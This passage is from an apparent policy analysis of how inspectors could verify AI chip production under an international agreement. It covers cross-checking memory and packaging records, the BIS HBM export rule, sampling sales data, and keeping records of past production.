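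Having few suppliers makes inspections easier but leaves fewer records to compare. Akimitsu measures market concentration with an index that adds up the squares of each company's percentage share, so a monopoly scores 10,000. HBM scores 4,174, equivalent to a market with 2.4 equal companies, and advanced packaging scores 8,100, equivalent to about 1.2. If TSMC's packaging records were false, there would be hardly any other packaging firms' records to check them against, so the evidence would have to come from TSMC's suppliers and customers.

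### An existing rule that requires matching

American export law already requires this kind of check in some cases. *BIS's License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)*, an export-control rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allows companies to send some HBM abroad for packaging without applying for a license. If the packaging plant is headquartered outside the United States and a list of partner countries, it must return the finished chips to the exporter. The exporter must then confirm that the chips contain as many HBM units as it shipped.

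A difference of more than 1 percent counts as a warning sign. The exporter must explain it before sending the finished chips to their designer or shipping any more HBM to the designer or packaging plant involved. If the exporter can't explain the difference, it must report it to BIS within 60 days of finding it. The rule also bars sales to distributors, which would block routes like the one through Samsung's distributor in Greater China.

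The rule covers only memory with a bandwidth below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimeter, or about 400 gigabytes per second for a stack measuring 11 by 11 millimeters. Each stack in an H100 provides about 670. The rule therefore doesn't apply to the memory in recent accelerators, though it is a useful model for monitoring them.

The 1 percent limit could be both too strict and too loose. The exporter counts only the HBM in finished chips, so a plant with a packaging yield below 99 percent would exceed the limit through ordinary scrap. If this often triggered warnings, companies might get used to explaining them all as failed packages. But a plant that received 8.2 million stacks could lose 82,000 of them, enough for about 10,000 B300s, without exceeding the limit.

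BIS also relies on the exporter to do the counting. The exporter keeps its own confirmation and provides a copy if BIS asks, so BIS might never learn of a false count. An international inspector would need to see both companies' records and count some of the packages independently.

### When one government controls every company

Matching records are much weaker evidence in China. Patel and colleagues write that Huawei wants to control the production of logic dies, memory and packaging. *SemiAnalysis' Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes a wider effort, closely supported by the Chinese state, to build domestic capacity at every step. A government with power over all these companies could give each of them the same false number to record, so the inspector would learn very little from finding that the records match.

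Even deciding which buildings to inspect could be difficult. SemiAnalysis describes two Chinese factory buildings joined by a bridge for moving wafers. They operate as one factory, but American rules treat them separately, so one is under sanctions while the other can still import some equipment. An inspector with access to only one building could not tell how many wafers had come from the other.

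Some evidence might still exist outside China. Tongfu, a Chinese packaging company, has a plant in Penang, Malaysia, and one of its filings names Huawei's chip design subsidiary as an important customer. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach*, Tongfu has declined to tell investors whether the plant packages Ascend chips. An outside analyst can't find out more, but Malaysia could require the plant to show its records to an inspector.

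Chinese officials might have similar doubts about the rest of the world's records. TSMC is based in Taiwan, SK hynix in South Korea and Nvidia in the United States, but Taiwan and South Korea both depend on the United States for their security. China might suspect that the three governments could agree to hide production, although this would involve many more people than falsifying a record at one company.

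In either case, inspectors would need evidence that doesn't depend on company records, such as their own counts of packages leaving the line. They could also look for foreign materials that the declared production doesn't explain. Employees are another source. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work as three separate ways to find hidden AI activity. It cautions that whistleblower programs depend on how many people are involved and how loyal they are. A secret packaging line would need engineers, technicians and suppliers, any of whom might report it.

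### What do verification proposals ask for?

Most proposals for international agreements would monitor chip production, but few give much detail about packaging or HBM. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight of them in *How to Catch a GPU*. Six include some form of production tracking, and three include inspections of chip factories.

Koopmanschap and Barten think production tracking could work today. In the system they describe, inspectors follow every new AI chip from front-end fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored data center. They base this view on how few companies make HBM or provide CoWoS packaging, and expect governments could stop production altogether if tracking failed. However, they consider only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or political obstacles.

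The treaty in *An International Agreement* is unusual in naming HBM and packaging among the steps to monitor. It would also halt production at any site that inspectors could not track. It leaves the monitoring methods, the definition of an AI chip and the final list of steps to an annex that nobody has written. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring* recommends starting with the same steps and uses almost the same wording, so it isn't independent support for monitoring them.

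Other proposals concentrate on the front-end:

- *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) suggests inspecting chip factories, watching for new ones and controlling equipment and materials. Its list of manufacturing measures doesn't mention packaging or HBM.
- *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections of semiconductor plants to find out how many chips they make.
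- *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) would have companies such as TSMC and SMIC help monitor new chips. The purpose is to stop designers from improving them, so it relies on chip designs and teardowns more than on counts.

These measures could miss a stockpile of dies that someone later packages in secret. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) comes closer to matching records. It proposes three separate systems to trace important components, record production and sales, and follow finished chips. An inspector could compare the component records with the production records, much as in the SK hynix and TSMC example.

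*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that factory inspections, including stock audits, would take less than a year to set up, and that tracking materials and components would take one to three years. Scher and Thiergart, who wrote the paper, have low confidence in these estimates, which assume political support as strong as the American response to the September 11 attacks. They leave the details of tracking chip production to future work.

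These proposals assume far more access than companies allow today. Inspectors would visit factories, install cameras, interview employees and see confidential records. Such access has precedents in arms control. A 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American and Soviet inspectors watch the exits of certain factories for 13 years, and weigh or X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. An accelerator is much easier to hide than a missile, so inspectors would have to search small packages too.

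Scrap still needs a rule. *An International Agreement* would treat broken chips as working ones until inspectors certify their destruction, and would ban the resale of their parts. This proposal covers chips already in use, but it could be extended to packages that fail at TSMC. The agreement's article on production also sets no threshold for how many missing parts would require inspectors to investigate.

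Such a limit could not be tight enough to enforce the treaty by itself. If inspectors could match the records for 2026 to within 0.1 percent, almost 16,000 of that year's roughly 15.8 million accelerators could still be missing. The treaty would require monitoring for any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s.

Inspectors would therefore have to follow individual chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes how they could check serial numbers in data centers against the numbers reported to BIS. It also warns that companies can stage an inspection, and cites the 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Scher and Thiergart add that ordinary serial numbers are not secure against a determined cheater.

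Packaging and memory totals could still show whether the list of serial numbers was complete. If TSMC made 990,000 working packages but the list had only 980,000 entries, inspectors would know to look for the other 10,000, which they wouldn't find by checking the chips already on the list.

### Future production and past production

Monitoring would be easiest for chips that companies have not yet made. Inspectors could count the parts in storage on the first day, seal the storerooms and watch the packaging lines. They could recount the stock every few months, so a mistake in one period would not carry over into the next.

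Past production is harder to check because the inspector can no longer count what was in a storeroom in 2024. Packaging lines also keep no physical trace of past output, unlike the graphite in a reactor. The inspector has to rely on old records of stock, scrap and deliveries, some of which companies may have lost or changed.

An agreement would still need to start with an estimate of past production. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if every new chip entered the monitoring system, inspectors would only have to search for chips made before the agreement. Subtracting the declared and destroyed chips from past production would show how many were missing. But even a 1 percent error in Epoch AI's total of 20.2 million chips would put that number off by about 200,000.

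*An International Agreement* suggests that international inspectors could examine samples of the sales data. If 1 percent of the entries were false and inspectors could recognize a false one, a random sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If only 0.1 percent were false, they would need a sample of about 3,000 for the same chance.

Sampling a company's own list would not reveal a delivery that the company had left out. To find one, inspectors would have to start with another company's records. For example, they could choose 300 shipments from SK hynix's list and look for each of them in TSMC's receipts.

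An inspector could go back only as far as the companies' surviving records. *An International Agreement* proposes collecting sales records from the "previous few years", but its article on production doesn't say how long companies must keep packaging or HBM records. BIS's HBM rule refers to the agency's general recordkeeping requirements, which have normally required companies to keep records for at least five years. A company that kept records only that long could discard those of the December 2024 shipments at the end of 2029.

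Losing the oldest records would have a limited effect on the total, because production has grown quickly. TSMC's CoWoS lines could process at most about 174,000 wafers in 2023, compared with at least 2 million in the following three years. Many of the older accelerators will also have broken or gone out of use by the time an agreement begins. But 1 percent of the 2023 wafers would be enough for about 49,000 H100s, so even a small gap in that year's records could hide a large cluster.

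Governments could preserve this evidence before they agree on a treaty by requiring memory makers, packaging firms and chip designers to keep their shipping, stock and scrap records for longer. The companies would not have to hand the records over to anyone. If inspectors later gained access, they could compare the records from each company, which would be hard to replace if they had been destroyed.
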